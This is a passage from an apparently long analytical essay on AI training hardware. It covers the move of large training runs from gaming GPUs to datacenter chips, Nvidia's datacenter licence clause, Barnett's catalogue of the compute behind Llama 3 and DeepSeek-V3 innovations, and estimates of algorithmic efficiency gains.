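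Strubell and colleagues report that the smaller version of BERT, Google's October 2018 language model, trained on 16 TPU chips for four days. It had 110 million parameters, about as many as GPT-1. The larger version used 64 chips and set most of the records. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for a week on 32 TPU chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on V100 datacenter chips in a Microsoft cluster with fast links. Training on 300 billion tokens took an estimated 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times GPT-1's total.

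| Model | Year | Hardware | Class | Time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford network, 11.2 billion parameters | 2013 | 64 GTX 680 | Gaming | 3 days | At most 2 × 10^19 |
| VGG, 16 layers | 2014 | 4 Titan Black | Titan | 2–3 weeks | 9 × 10^18 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 8 or 16 Titan X | Titan | 3–5 days | 1–2 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, larger model | 2017 | 8 P100 | Datacenter | 3.5 days | At most 3 × 10^19 |
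| ELMo | 2018 | 3 GTX 1080 | Gaming | 2 weeks | At most 3 × 10^19 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 8 P6000 (probably) | Workstation | 1 month | 8 × 10^19 |
| BERT, smaller model | 2018 | 16 TPU | Datacenter | 4 days | At most 3 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32 TPU | Datacenter | 1 week | About 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 cluster | Datacenter | Not stated | 3 × 10^23 |

The figures marked "at most" assume the chips ran at full speed throughout, so the real totals were lower. GPT-2's figure assumes 40% utilisation.

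### Where the Titans belong

The Titan Black and the first Titan X were part of the GeForce line and cost $999 at launch. Gamers could buy them in shops, and cheaper gaming cards used the same chips. The extra money mainly bought more memory. The Titan Black had 6 GB, while the GTX 780 Ti, with the same number of cores, had 3 GB.

Researchers chose Titans partly for their memory. *MatConvNet* had to run the 16-layer VGG network on 22 images at a time to fit in a Titan Black's 6 GB. A 3 GB card would have held fewer than half as many images, because the parameters and their gradients take up the same space regardless of the number of images.

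Later Titans were closer to professional hardware. Nvidia dropped the GeForce name from the 2016 Titan X. The 2017 Titan V cost $2,999 and used the same chip design as the V100. But Nvidia's driver licence covers "GeForce or Titan" products together.

On balance, the Titan Black and the first Titan X count as gaming cards, though at the very top of the range. Excluding them would remove VGG and Deep Speech 2 from the list of results on gaming cards, leaving ELMo as the only leading result in the table on ordinary gaming cards after 2013.

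### Why the largest runs moved

#### Memory

In 2017 a P100 had only modestly more memory than a GTX 1080 Ti (16 GB versus 11 GB), and either had enough for the Transformer. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* explains that beyond about a billion parameters, a single GPU could not hold both a model and the extra numbers needed to train it. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-2 needed about 25 GB and GPT-3 about 2,800 GB.

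No single gaming or datacenter chip could hold GPT-3. It had to be spread over at least 88 V100s with 32 GB of memory each, or at least 255 GTX 1080 Tis, which have less memory. Splitting a model over more chips means more data has to travel between them, so memory mattered largely because it reduced this traffic.

#### Links between chips

Deep Speech 2 shows that the links between cards could slow training even when all eight cards were in one server. With standard software, the cards spent 13.6 hours exchanging gradients during one pass through the training data. Amodei and colleagues cut this to 41 minutes by writing their own version, which passes data around the cards in a ring and avoids unnecessary copies. The new code made full training runs 2.5 times faster.

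Good software could therefore make up for slow links in a small group of cards, but it helped less as chips got faster. If the arithmetic in the Transformer's one-second step took only 0.2 seconds, the 0.1-second exchange over PCIe would take half as long as the arithmetic instead of a tenth as long. Datacenter chips had NVLink, a faster connection between chips, from 2016. Nvidia added a connector to some gaming cards in 2018, but it joined only two cards, which was little help in training a model that needed hundreds of chips.

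#### Low-precision matrix units

For years the main technical difference between Nvidia's gaming and datacenter products was 64-bit arithmetic. According to Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres*, Nvidia deliberately limited it on gaming cards. Physicists and engineers often need that precision, but neural networks do not, so machine learning made gaming cards attractive to datacenters.

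The V100 of 2017 changed this with its Tensor Cores, which worked on 16-bit numbers. According to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018), a V100 cost over $9,000 and a GTX 1080 Ti $699. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 cost about $640 per TFLOP/s and the gaming card about $60. With Tensor Cores, the V100 cost about $80 per TFLOP/s. The gaming card had no Tensor Cores and was extremely slow in 16-bit arithmetic, so it lost most of its price advantage on jobs that could use the lower precision.

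In 2017 OpenAI trained a network on 40 GB of Amazon product reviews, and one pass through the text took four Titan Xs about a month. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues trained a network of the same size on 128 V100s and made three passes in four hours. That is about 170 GPU-hours per pass instead of 2,900, roughly a 17-fold reduction. The V100's peak speed was about 11 times the Titan X's, so the rest of the reduction presumably came from better software and larger batches.

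Gaming cards got Tensor Cores in 2018, but Nvidia halved their speed when they add up results in 32-bit form, as training usually requires.

#### Reliability

Nvidia told The Register that it had not designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat and round-the-clock use of server racks. Its datacenter products came with a three-year warranty for such use and guaranteed supply. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and some users did run these cards heavily. Strubell and colleagues examined the records of a language project that used about 60 GPUs on average for 172 days, with Titan Xs doing 72% of the work.

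Failures matter more as clusters grow, because in most large training runs every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. If each card fails once in five years, a machine with eight cards has a failure every seven or eight months, but a cluster of 10,000 has one about every four and a half hours, so it needs spare parts, monitoring and frequent saved copies of the model. Datacenter chips corrected memory errors automatically, unlike gaming cards of the time.

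#### Who ran the largest jobs

The move away from gaming cards partly reflected a change in who was training the largest models. Google had never relied on gaming cards for its largest jobs, using ordinary processors in 2012 and later its own TPUs. As training budgets grew, companies with datacenters overtook the university groups and young labs that had bought cards in shops. Most of the language models Strubell and colleagues studied came from outside universities. A server with eight GTX 1080 Tis cost about $20,000, according to the same paper, while The Register gave a price of about $150,000 for Nvidia's DGX-1 with V100s. A university might well choose the cheaper machine, but a company planning to use thousands of chips had more reason to pay for fast links and support.

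Some of the new spending produced very little improvement. One search for a better Transformer design would have taken 31 years on a machine with eight P100s, and it raised the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points.

### The licence clause

At the end of 2017, Nvidia added a clause to its GeForce licence that read "The SOFTWARE is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The clause applied only to the driver, the program that lets a computer control the card, but a GeForce card is of little use for training without Nvidia's driver.

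It is unclear exactly when Nvidia added the clause banning datacenter use to its GeForce licence. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* gives 30 November 2017, based on a notice from the Japanese hosting company Sakura. The Register found a saved copy of the licence from 31 December that did not include the clause. Nvidia may have updated different copies at different times.

Nvidia said it wanted to prevent misuse of cards that were unsuited to large server rooms. Many customers suspected that it wanted to protect sales of its more expensive chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. The blockchain exception supports the customers' view, since mining also runs cards hot and nonstop. Morris (2018) suggested in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* that Nvidia was happy to take short-term sales from a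 cryptocurrency boom it did not expect to last.

The clause had some effect on companies that rented out gaming cards. TechPowerUp reported that Sakura suspended its Titan X servers. Research groups had less to fear, because Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit research below datacenter scale. But Nvidia never defined "datacenter" in the licence, and told The Register it would discuss unlicensed uses with customers case by case.

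The clause came too late to explain why the largest runs moved. Google was already using TPUs, and OpenAI had rented its 1,600 cloud GPUs more than a year earlier. The clause did make it harder to build a commercial cloud from cheap gaming cards. Nvidia's February 2025 version keeps the ban but no longer has the blockchain exception. But buyers were putting RTX 5090s into AI servers in bulk in 2026, so the clause does not reliably keep gaming cards out of datacenters.

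### When the break came

The largest training runs moved off gaming cards in 2016 and 2017. In 2013 the largest known network trained on 64 gaming cards, and at the end of 2015 Baidu was still training Deep Speech 2, a leading speech system, on Titan cards. In 2016 OpenAI's experiment outgrew its Titan X cards and moved to the cloud, and AlphaGo used more than ten times as many GPU-hours as Deep Speech 2. By the end of 2017, AlphaZero was using thousands of TPUs, and no run on gaming cards used nearly as much compute.

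Cheaper hardware continued to produce record results for another one or two years, depending on the field. In translation, the record moved to datacenter chips in June 2017 with the Transformer, although gaming cards could have trained it. In language understanding, ELMo set records using three GTX 1080s in early 2018, and GPT-1 set more using workstation cards that June. BERT, trained on 64 TPU chips, beat both in October.

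Gaming cards could still have done the arithmetic for GPT-3 in 2020. At 40% utilisation, about 9,000 GTX 1080 Tis would have performed the required 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. But each copy of the model would have filled at least 32 eight-card servers, and those servers would have had to exchange data at every layer. Training the model this way would have required a supercomputer network like the one Coates and colleagues used in 2013, but far larger, and a building with power and cooling for more than a thousand servers.

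## How much of today's method was developed on small hardware

After the largest training runs moved to datacenters, people with small machines could still develop methods that companies with thousands of chips later adopted. One way to find out how often this happened is to list the techniques used in a recent model and look up the hardware each was developed on.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and three of their predecessors. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, were among the best open-weight models of their time, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and their developers described the training in detail. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict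 text. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

### How the catalogue works

For each innovation, Barnett estimated two numbers for the paper that introduced it: the total FLOP of its experiments, mainly the sum over every model trained, and the combined peak speed of the hardware. For the Transformer, the estimates are 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the variants that Google trained to see which parts of the design mattered, and 84.8 TFLOP/s for the eight P100s. Some values came from correspondence with the original researchers. The catalogue has no hardware speed for 13 of the 36 innovations.

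Nine innovations took negligible compute to develop. Eight of them produce the same mathematical result faster or with fewer resources, so a short test is enough to show they work.

A related entry, with a small but measurable total, shows why such work can be so cheap. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, changed how a program computes attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others. For one token, attention computes a score s_i against every token i and uses the scores to average the tokens' values v_i:

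attention = Σ v_i e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_i)

Programs normally stored all the scores, so doubling the length of a text quadrupled the memory needed. Rabe and Staats processed the tokens in chunks, kept running totals of the two sums, and divided at the end. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, they also tracked the largest score so far and rescaled the totals by it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the extra memory fell from 1 GB to 17 MB. The formula had not changed, so they mainly had to check that the old and new programs gave the same numbers. The results matched to within 1.8 × 10^-7. They ran the measurements on a single TPUv3 chip.

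### Growth and caps

Excluding the negligible entries, the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Hardware speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then found that a legal cap on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2's training run would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

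In the appendix table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less compute than GPT-2, which used about 10^21 FLOP. But nine of those 18 are the negligible ones, which needed no real training runs. Of the 27 innovations that did need them, only nine took less compute than GPT-2. Six of the nine negligible ones used more hardware than eight H100s, so a hardware cap at that level would have blocked them even though a FLOP cap would not.

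Of the 23 innovations with a stated speed, 13 fit within the hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett considers the two caps separately, but only ten of the 23 would have passed both together.

### Recounting for gaming cards

Eight RTX 4090s are a closer test for gaming cards than eight H100s, which are datacenter hardware. The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, and eight of them fit in one large server. Each reaches about 165 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 1,300 for all eight. Eight of the 23 innovations with a stated speed fall within that limit.

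| Type of innovation | Entries | With a stated speed | Range of speeds (TFLOP/s) | Within eight RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 5 | 85–2,200 | 3 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 | 23–2,000 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 7 | 6 | 4.5–349,440 | 3 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Parallel training | 9 | 9 | 4,992–479,232 | 0 |
| Training procedure | 6 | 1 | 329 | 1 |

Eight of the 23 innovations with a stated speed, or 35%, could have run on eight gaming cards, but the share for the whole catalogue is probably lower. At 40% utilisation, eight RTX 4090s perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Nine of the 13 innovations without a stated speed took at least 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about four years of work for those cards. The share for the whole catalogue would be 12 of 36, or a third, if the other four could all have run on eight gaming cards, and 8 of 36, or 22%, if none could.

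Two entries near the limit are doubtful. SwiGLU, a type of layer, is listed as outside it at 1,440 TFLOP/s. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) reports using a 32-core TPUv2 cluster, and Barnett's figure equals 32 times 45 TFLOP/s. But 45 TFLOP/s is the speed of a whole TPUv2 chip, which has two cores, so the cluster probably ran at 720 TFLOP/s and SwiGLU belongs inside the limit. LLM.int8(), a method for shrinking models, is listed as inside the limit at 1,248 TFLOP/s, the speed of four A100 datacenter chips. Its developers also used eight A100s for a comparison, which would put it outside and leave the total number of entries inside the limit unchanged.

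Speed is a strict test, because researchers can run slower cards for longer. Of the 27 innovations with a measurable FLOP total, 16 used less compute than those eight cards could supply in a year. Two of the 16 are methods for training across many chips, which nobody could test properly on eight. That leaves 14 that the eight cards could have handled within a year, provided the models fit in their memory.

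### Why some changes were cheap

The innovations that needed little compute are mostly small changes whose benefit shows up in a small model. One example is byte-pair encoding, which many language models use to cut text into tokens. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used it to help translation networks handle words they hadn't been trained on. The program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merges it into one symbol, and repeats. After a few rounds, common pieces such as "low" and "er" are single symbols, and the program can build "lower" from them even if that word never appeared in the training text.

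In the German text, 59,500 merges cut the vocabulary from 1.75 million words to 63,000 pieces and made the text only 12% longer. Finding the merges only requires counting. Most of the computation went into training translation networks to check that the pieces helped, which took about a week per network. The best version raised accuracy on rare German words from 36.8% to 41.8%.

AdamW is a correction to Adam, which divides each parameter's adjustment by the typical size of its gradients. Researchers often add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Common software mixed the decay into the gradient, so Adam divided it too, and parameters with large gradients shrank less than they should have. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division:

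new θ = θ − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × θ

Here θ is the parameter, η is the step size, m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the strength of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter tested AdamW by training image networks with 11.6 and 25.6 million parameters on small pictures, including those in CIFAR-10. At Adam's default step size, AdamW made 15% fewer errors than Adam. OpenAI used AdamW for GPT-1 the following year.

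RMSNorm simplifies a step that keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction did not matter and divided only by the root mean square:

RMS(a) = √((a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / n)

Translation quality stayed about the same, and training took 7% to 64% less time depending on the model and software. The saving for a Transformer was at the bottom of that range.

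SwiGLU came from trying out variants of a Transformer layer. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU multiplies the input by two matrices separately, then multiplies the results together, number by number, so that one acts as a gate on the other. In 2020, Shazeer compared eight layer designs in models of equal size. At 0.15 seconds a step, each full pretraining run took about 22 hours. SwiGLU was one of the two best, and Shazeer attributed its success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

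Current models still rely on these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual AdamW setting for training large language models. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position by rotating its numbers through an angle that depends on that position. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a core component of Transformers for language, images and 3D.

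#### Parallel training

All nine methods for parallel training used more computing power than eight RTX 4090s provide. Six of them took negligible FLOP, but showing that a method works on a thousand chips requires a thousand chips, even if only for an hour. The slowest hardware used for any of the nine ran at 4,992 TFLOP/s, and four methods used at least 64,000 TFLOP/s.

Much of this work does not show up as better efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that as chips get faster and clusters larger, engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation where it was. Someone training on a few gaming cards has little use for most of these methods. ZeRO-Offload is an exception. It moves some of the numbers needed for training into the computer's main memory, which helps most when a card has little memory of its own. Yet its developers tested it on hardware with a speed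 of 16,000 TFLOP/s, equal to 128 V100s.

### Which innovations actually ran on gaming cards

If an innovation needs no more speed than eight RTX 4090s provide, someone could develop it on gaming cards now, but doing so was often harder when it first appeared. The stated speed for rotary embeddings, which appeared in early 2021, is 1,000 TFLOP/s. Matching that would have taken about 14 RTX 3090s, the top GeForce card at the time.

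Some of the original papers name their hardware. For others, Barnett's totals are precise enough to suggest which cards the researchers used.

| Innovation | Year | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Hardware | Ran on gaming cards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | 4.5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 22.58 | Probably four GTX Titan Blacks | Probably |
| Transformer | 2017 | 84.8 | Eight P100s | No |
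| AdamW | 2017 | 329.1 | Probably 30 Titan Xs (2016 version) | Borderline |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 149.42 | Titan X (2016 version), RTX 2080 Ti, V100 | Partly |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 1,000 | Probably eight V100s | Probably not |
| Memory-efficient attention | 2021 | 123 | One TPUv3 | No |
| LLM.int8() | 2022 | 1,248 | A40s and A100s | No |

RMSNorm is the clearest case, because its paper reports timings from a gaming card. Zhang and Sennrich timed an image network on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and most of their other networks on a 2016 Titan X. Their Transformer test, the most relevant to today's models, ran on a V100. Barnett's 149.42 TFLOP/s is the sum of the three cards' speeds (10.97 for the Titan X, 13.45 for the RTX 2080 Ti and 125 for the V100). The V100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the other two for 32-bit, so the catalogue's speeds are not strictly comparable.

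Sennrich and colleagues do not name their cards, but the catalogue's figure of 22.58 TFLOP/s matches four Titan Blacks at 5.645 each. Its figure for AdamW, 329.1 TFLOP/s, is likewise 30 times the speed of the 2016 Titan X. Loshchilov and Hutter credit a state computing programme in Baden-Württemberg without naming a card, so Barnett may have learned the details from them. Thirty separate cards would have suited their experiments, which involved training many small networks with different settings. The 2016 Titan X is a borderline case because it no longer had the GeForce name.

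Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues had gaming cards in mind in *LLM.int8()* (2022), but they reported results only on A40s and A100s, which are data-centre cards. Their method stores a model's parameters as 8-bit integers, which halves the memory needed to run it. Plain rounding fails on large models because a few of the numbers inside them are up to 20 times larger than the rest, so the method keeps those few in 16-bit form and does more than 99.9% of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Dettmers and colleagues calculated that a 175-billion-parameter model would then fit on a server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards.

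One of the eight certainly ran partly on gaming cards, and two more probably ran on cards that count as gaming hardware or come close. All three came from universities, while the four known or likely to have run on datacenter chips came at least partly from companies. Researchers seem to have used whatever their employer had. FlashAttention, a fast 2022 version of memory-efficient attention, falls just outside the limit. Its total of 2,539.721 TFLOP/s matches eight A100s plus one RTX 3090 and one T4, a small datacenter chip. The university team behind it therefore probably used a gaming card for a minor part of the work.

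### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counts only the experiments that made it into a paper. Researchers also run many that fail, so the real totals are higher. This has a limited effect on the results because the innovations vary so much in how much compute they used. If every project had used ten times the published compute, the number that used no more than GPT-2 would fall from 18 to 14. The catalogue also records the compute researchers used, which may be well above what they needed, since with less hardware they would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

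Validation at scale is a more serious gap. AdamW was first tested on networks thousands of times smaller than the models that now use it, and a company about to spend millions on a training run will want to see a method work on something larger. The catalogue contains one direct comparison between the compute used to develop a method and the compute another company used to test it. A US company used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test the method for itself.

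New work also depends on earlier work that the catalogue does not count as part of it. The unusually large values that Dettmers and colleagues dealt with spread to every layer only in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. They could study the problem because Meta, where Dettmers did most of the work, had already trained models of that size.

Barnett's analysis omits unpublished methods from closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs have the most hardware, so including those methods would probably lower the share developed on small machines. The analysis also omits post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Including it would raise the share, because post-training generally took much less compute than pretraining when Barnett wrote, but companies were already increasing their spending on it.

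A count of innovations also treats them all as equally important. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* estimates that 91% of efficiency gains at large scale came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training data described by the Chinchilla scaling laws. Google developed the Transformer on eight P100s. Developing the scaling laws took 10^23 FLOP, which would take more than six years on eight RTX 4090s.

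### Where the trend points

The innovations that took little compute are mostly old. Eight of the 36 innovations date from 2024, and seven of those took at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The eighth, a method for spreading work evenly in models that use only some of their parameters at a time, took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or two months on eight RTX 4090s. Architecture changes also take more compute than they used to. DeepSeek's new form of attention, which saves memory when the model runs, took almost 4,000 times as much compute as the Transformer. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale, so developers have good reason to test them on large models.

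Small experiments can still measure some gains. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested known innovations on nanoGPT, a small language model. Together, the innovations that help at any scale were equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute.

Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding negligible ones, will require about 10^24 FLOP and hardware running at 10^6 TFLOP/s, the speed of around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow algorithmic progress, and it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Matching that speed would take about 4,800 RTX 5090s, and eight of those cards would need 47 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

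The hardware projection is weaker than the compute projection because none of the eight innovations from 2024 has a stated hardware speed. The speed trend therefore ends in November 2023, and Barnett extends it by more than four years. Both trends describe what well-funded researchers chose to use while chips were plentiful. Barnett expects that under a strict cap, researchers would turn to experiments that need less compute and methods that suit smaller models.

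## How fast better algorithms lower the compute needed

Barnett's catalogue counts innovations but doesn't measure how much compute they save. If better methods cut the compute needed severalfold every year, someone with a few gaming cards could eventually train a model that once required a datacenter. How soon depends on how fast the compute needed falls, and on whether small developers save as much as large ones.

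The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old / C_new

The gain from a newer method is C_old / C_new, where C_old is the FLOP an older method needs to reach some level of performance and C_new is the FLOP the newer method needs to reach the same level. If the older method needs 10^22 FLOP and the newer one 2.5 × 10^21, the gain is 4.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain from an innovation as a function f(C), where C is the compute used by the older method. The newer method needs only C/f(C) to match its performance. If f(C) changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent. For example, an innovation might save three-quarters of the compute in a large training run and almost none in a small one. Researchers often quote one gain for each innovation, as if it applied to runs of every size. Sometimes the gain is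 undefined, because the older method levels off and could never match the newer one.

### Rates inferred from past models

In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source image networks and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so by 2019 the same accuracy required about 10^16 FLOP.

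Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turned to text. They did not retrain old models. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to them. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that parameters and tokens become more effective every year at a steady rate, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger one from 2015, and estimated the rates that best fitted the results. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add together. If parameters and tokens each became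 twice as effective every 16.8 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

The central estimate was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months implies a yearly gain between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is usually given as 22,000-fold. Halving every eight months would produce that gain in less than ten years. Spread over the full eleven years, it averages 2.5-fold a year.

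This method cannot easily separate better algorithms from larger runs, because newer models generally had both. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might make the estimated total about ten times smaller. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, a few of which let the effect of scale change over time. Those few predicted the results almost as well as the version they chose, so it is hard to determine from the data whether the gain is steady or depends on scale.

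Other estimates are similar to the eight-month halving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the gain is a factor of about 4 a year, and with an estimate of about 3 a year based on the falling price of using open models. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

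### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates are much higher when they measure how little compute a newcomer needs to match an existing model. This method finds the first model to reach a given score on a set of tests, then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 16 a year at the median score level, and nearly 60 on a weighted average. The median is the safer number because the results vary so widely, with a yearly fall of only twofold at one score level and about 30,000-fold at another.

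Catching up is easier than going first because a newcomer can train on text written by a stronger model, a technique called distillation, and already knows the goal is achievable. These estimates also include post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. Some of the gain comes from training models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues, citing other work, estimate that this is equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost more to run, so part of the expense has moved from training to use. Newer models are also more likely to have trained on material resembling the test questions.

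The catch-up rate is more relevant for someone hoping to copy last year's model on gaming cards, but much of that rate depends on someone else having already trained a stronger model.

### Looking for the 22,000

If methods had improved 22,000-fold, a modern model should need far more compute to train without those improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer. They replaced one component at a time with an older version (an ablation) and measured the FLOP each model needed to reach the same loss.

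The gains were small. The largest, a 1.87-fold reduction in compute, came from applying RMSNorm before each layer's main computation instead of after it. AdamW cut compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler optimiser. Rotary embeddings cut it by 1.44 compared with the original Transformer's way of marking positions, and SwiGLU cut it by 1.17. The common schedules for changing the step size during training differed by less than 5%.

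The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward) with Transformers, gives 21.7. But when the team compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. For improvements the team could not test, published estimates are a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (which uses only some of a model's parameters on each token), about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by these factors gives a total of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

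#### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appeared only in larger runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and plotted the loss against compute. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, each design followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

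The early-style Transformer's gain over an LSTM slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, because it is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. The two kinds of Transformer had nearly the same scaling exponent, which suggests that the smaller changes made since 2017 help about equally at every scale.

At the scale of 2017 training runs, the fitted curves imply that the modern Transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 77. Ho and colleagues had attributed a factor of 60 to the same step, and Sanderson and colleagues a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. These estimates are reasonably close, given how different the methods were.

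The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla rule. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion. A developer using the Chinchilla rule could match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less compute, and the reduction is greater in larger runs.

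Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The total efficiency gain over LSTMs at that scale is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year from 2012 to 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
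| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the gain over the whole period may be only a factor of about 20. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which would have given a factor of 32 in ten years.

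#### How firm these figures are

The experiments took only three days on eight V100s, and by the 6ND rule the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Extending the curves to 2023 scale therefore means extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves fixed at the measured loss for 10^16 FLOP. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The two big changes have accounted for about 90% of the total in each version, and for a majority across the sensitivity tests.

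The factor of 352 is also uncertain because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well but never did the same for LSTMs, the baseline. Better settings might make LSTMs scale better and shrink the factor. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before Chinchilla, which is unclear for many models.

The team did not test changes in training data or innovations from after 2023, such as the memory-saving attention in DeepSeek-V3. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* extends the comparison to more recent small-scale work, using a contest in which entrants train a model like the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s.

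### What reaches a gaming card

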